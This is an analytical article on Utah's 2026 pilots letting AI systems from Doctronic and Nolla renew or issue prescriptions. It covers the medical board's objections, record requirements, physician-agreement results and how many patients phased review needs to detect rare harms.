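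Phase one is assistive because a physician decides every case. Autonomous use begins in phase two, when a patient may have taken a drug for several days before a physician notices that she shouldn't have it. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before the pilot moves on, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no pass mark, so the office can decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

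The pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. All results so far therefore come from using the AI to assist clinicians.

### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend that it suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Their main medical argument was that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a dose may need adjusting, a side effect may have appeared, or the drug may have stopped working.

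The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and said it should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

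The state was right that the pilot posed little immediate danger, since a physician could still stop any renewal. But that answer won't apply to phases two and three, and the board was objecting largely to where the pilot was heading. The American College of Physicians made this objection more directly in its own letter. It opposed letting AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, and pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The consumer group Public Citizen also supported a suspension in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026).

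The board and the office have since set up a joint working group. This is sensible, though the state could have had the board's advice for free before the launch.

### How refills work in ordinary practice

The board's claim is closer to good practice than to usual practice. Doctors often authorise several refills at once, and nobody reassesses the patient each time she collects one. Doctronic's proposal cites an article that the AMA itself published in 2024, "Physicians can save 2 hours a day with annual prescription refills".

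Even when a prescription has run out and needs a new authorisation, the review can be brief. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. The office concedes that there is a lack of good national figures on how thorough these reviews are. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

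Doctronic's system may well ask a patient more questions than a hurried clinician would. So if usual care is the standard, the board can't reject the system merely because it falls short of a full reassessment.

But the office also admits that these comparisons favour Doctronic. A doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, whereas Doctronic's system can renew a prescription more than once before the patient has to see a clinician. A patient's history matters most in long-term treatment. Someone whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel well and answer every question honestly. A recent blood test would reveal the problem, but nothing in her answers would lead the system to stop her metformin, a diabetes drug that can become dangerous when the kidneys fail.

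The board is therefore right that patients need reassessment, but how often depends on the drug. A patient who has taken the same antihistamine for ten years can safely go much longer between reassessments than a patient on a blood thinner.

### Whether to require the patient's record

The May memorandum was mainly about whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's health record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but the health record may also show kidney function, blood pressure, a new pregnancy, or a specialist's decision to stop the drug.

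The office considered three options. The first would require Doctronic to retrieve the record or give the patient a free telehealth appointment before renewing anything. The second would require it to recommend one of these, but it could still serve patients who declined both after asking them why. The third would leave the rules unchanged. The office chose the second option.

Its main reason was access. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and many of them might have no record that Doctronic could retrieve. These patients could still have had the free telehealth appointment under the strict option. The rule would have shut out only people who refused both, so it would probably have denied access to fewer than 22.1% of adults.

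The office also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a record matters most, but this is only partly true. The memorandum itself gives metformin as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant, and statins as one for which liver tests are. Both are on the list, as is levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose depends on blood tests.

The office did propose tighter rules for some of the riskier drugs:

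| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding before every refill; first supply lasts 30 days; physician visit at about 90 days, then review twice a year; current laboratory results on file |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at 60 days and then every quarter |
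| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at 90 days |

These rules are a better answer to the board than a reassessment at every refill or a general recommendation to share records, because they require a test or a visit for drugs that need one. They also resulted from the dispute, since members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised several of these drugs.

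The office found another problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. By about June, the state had removed one drug from the list and reported updates to the terms and the health record requirements, according to *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board.

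Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company is as responsible for mistakes as a prescribing doctor would be. A patient injured in the pilot might have to pay for a lawsuit to settle that question.

### The first five months

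The state published results from the first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| What the system did | What the first physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
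| Passed the request to a physician | Agreed that a physician should decide | 19 |
| Passed the request to a physician | Thought the system overly cautious | 9 |

When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal was fine. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. So in about two of the original 100 requests, the system recommended a renewal that neither physician approved.

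The 97% approval rate is generous because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so her review could only raise the rate. If she had also checked the 66 renewals the first approved, she would probably have questioned a few of them.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Some patients would then get their medicine sooner. But if the system sent physicians fewer of the nine requests it could have approved, it would probably also send them fewer of the 19 that needed a physician. The state says it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious, which seems right this early in the pilot.

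Tuning would also make the existing results less useful, because they come from the system before the change. Mello warned in a JAMA Health Forum commentary that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah could guard against this by returning the pilot to an earlier phase after any substantial change.

### What the physicians' agreement shows

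The results are reasonable evidence that the system doesn't often make obvious mistakes. Physicians could have objected to any renewal, and they accepted most. The state also reports that physicians agree with the system as often as with one another. If so, much of the disagreement may be over cases on which competent doctors differ.

However, agreement doesn't prove that the renewals were correct. The physicians judged each request from the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the system didn't discover it, the physician was unlikely to either. Physicians who had questioned the patients or seen their full records might have agreed less often.

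The reviewers also work with Doctronic, which needs good results to reach the next phase. Even honest reviewers may give the system the benefit of the doubt or miss some of its errors. If they accept half of the wrong renewals, as participants in Choudhury's experiment did with wrong advice, the true number of wrong renewals is twice the number they catch.

The sample was also small. If physicians had reviewed 200 recommended renewals, for example, 91% agreement would be compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 94%.

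The state has begun an independent review of the data. The most useful version would have outside physicians decide each case from the patient's full record before seeing the system's answer. That would test whether the system gathers enough information, which is the board's main doubt. It would also help settle the argument about records, since the first reviewers, when they objected, usually wanted more information.

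Agreement with physicians also can't show whether patients benefit. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risks at worst. But the office acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about convenience, such as help at any hour and in several languages. An outside team had also found ways someone might deliberately exploit the system, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

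Doctronic's founders justify the pilot by pointing to the roughly 125,000 deaths a year in the United States that researchers associate with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. But some patients stop taking a drug because of its price or side effects, and easier renewal doesn't solve those problems. Utah could measure the benefit by offering the service to a random selection of patients whose prescriptions are about to run out, then comparing how many days they go without their medicine with the number for patients who weren't offered it. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people who seek out an AI service may differ in health and in how reliably they take their medicines.

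### Acne and the newer pilots

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI write initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's system assesses a patient's acne and may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, describes a one-year pilot. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

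The two pilots loosen physicians' review in much the same way, but Nolla's does so sooner:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renew an existing prescription | Choose a first treatment for acne |
| Physician approves each prescription beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Physicians check a sample | 5% to 10% a month | Every week |

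Nolla's system makes a harder decision than Doctronic's. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions after a clinician has diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. Nolla's has to recognise acne and choose the treatment, and it could mistake another skin condition for acne.

Nolla's mistakes should usually do less harm, though, and be easier to spot. The wrong cream may irritate the skin or do nothing, and the patient can see within weeks whether her face is getting better, whereas she can't see whether her blood pressure tablets are damaging her kidneys. This is a good reason to let Nolla move faster, but it doesn't show that 100 patients is the right number.

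Utah also seems to have learned from its dispute over Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's output, and the office reviews those terms before launch. The agreement also lets the company share data with outside auditors whom the office has vetted. The state added both protections to the Doctronic pilot only after it had begun.

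Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two more companies, Legion and August AI, have pilots, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. It is also considering longer-term arrangements, such as a monitored "digital residency" for AI before it gets a licence.

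### How many patients it takes

Phased review is good at finding common problems before they affect many people. If one renewal in 50 were seriously wrong, the first 250 patients would probably include about five such cases, and the chance of including none would be less than 1%. Physicians could stop those renewals before the patients took the renewed medication, if they recognised the errors.

Rare harms are much harder to detect. If each patient has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance that none of *n* patients is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So if nobody is harmed among *n* patients, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

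Only patients whose prescriptions went out without prior approval should count for this purpose, because in phase one a physician might have prevented the harm. Even a perfect record would leave room for a fairly high rate:

| Patients treated without prior approval, none seriously harmed | Harm could still affect as many as |
|---|---|
| 400 (Nolla's second stage) | 1 in 133 |
| 1,000 (Doctronic's second phase) | 1 in 333 |
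| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A rate of one in 333 might be acceptable for irritated skin, but it would be alarming for major bleeding that better prescribing would have prevented. Showing that the system does no worse than usual care requires even more patients, because usual care also harms some people. If one patient in 1,000 suffered serious harm under usual care, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that the system had doubled the rate.

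Utah could reach such numbers only in phase three, when physicians read few of the renewals. Suppose the system then renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are seriously wrong. If physicians review 5% at random, their sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten. Reviewing 10% reduces that chance to about 35%, but the physicians would still usually see only one or two of the errors and might not recognise them.

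Tracking what happens to every patient would be more effective. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harms "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never think to tell the company that renewed her prescription. With patients' consent, the state could match the pilot's users to hospital and death records and compare them with similar patients who renewed the same drugs in the usual way. This matching could start in phase two, so that it is already under way when physicians stop reviewing every case.
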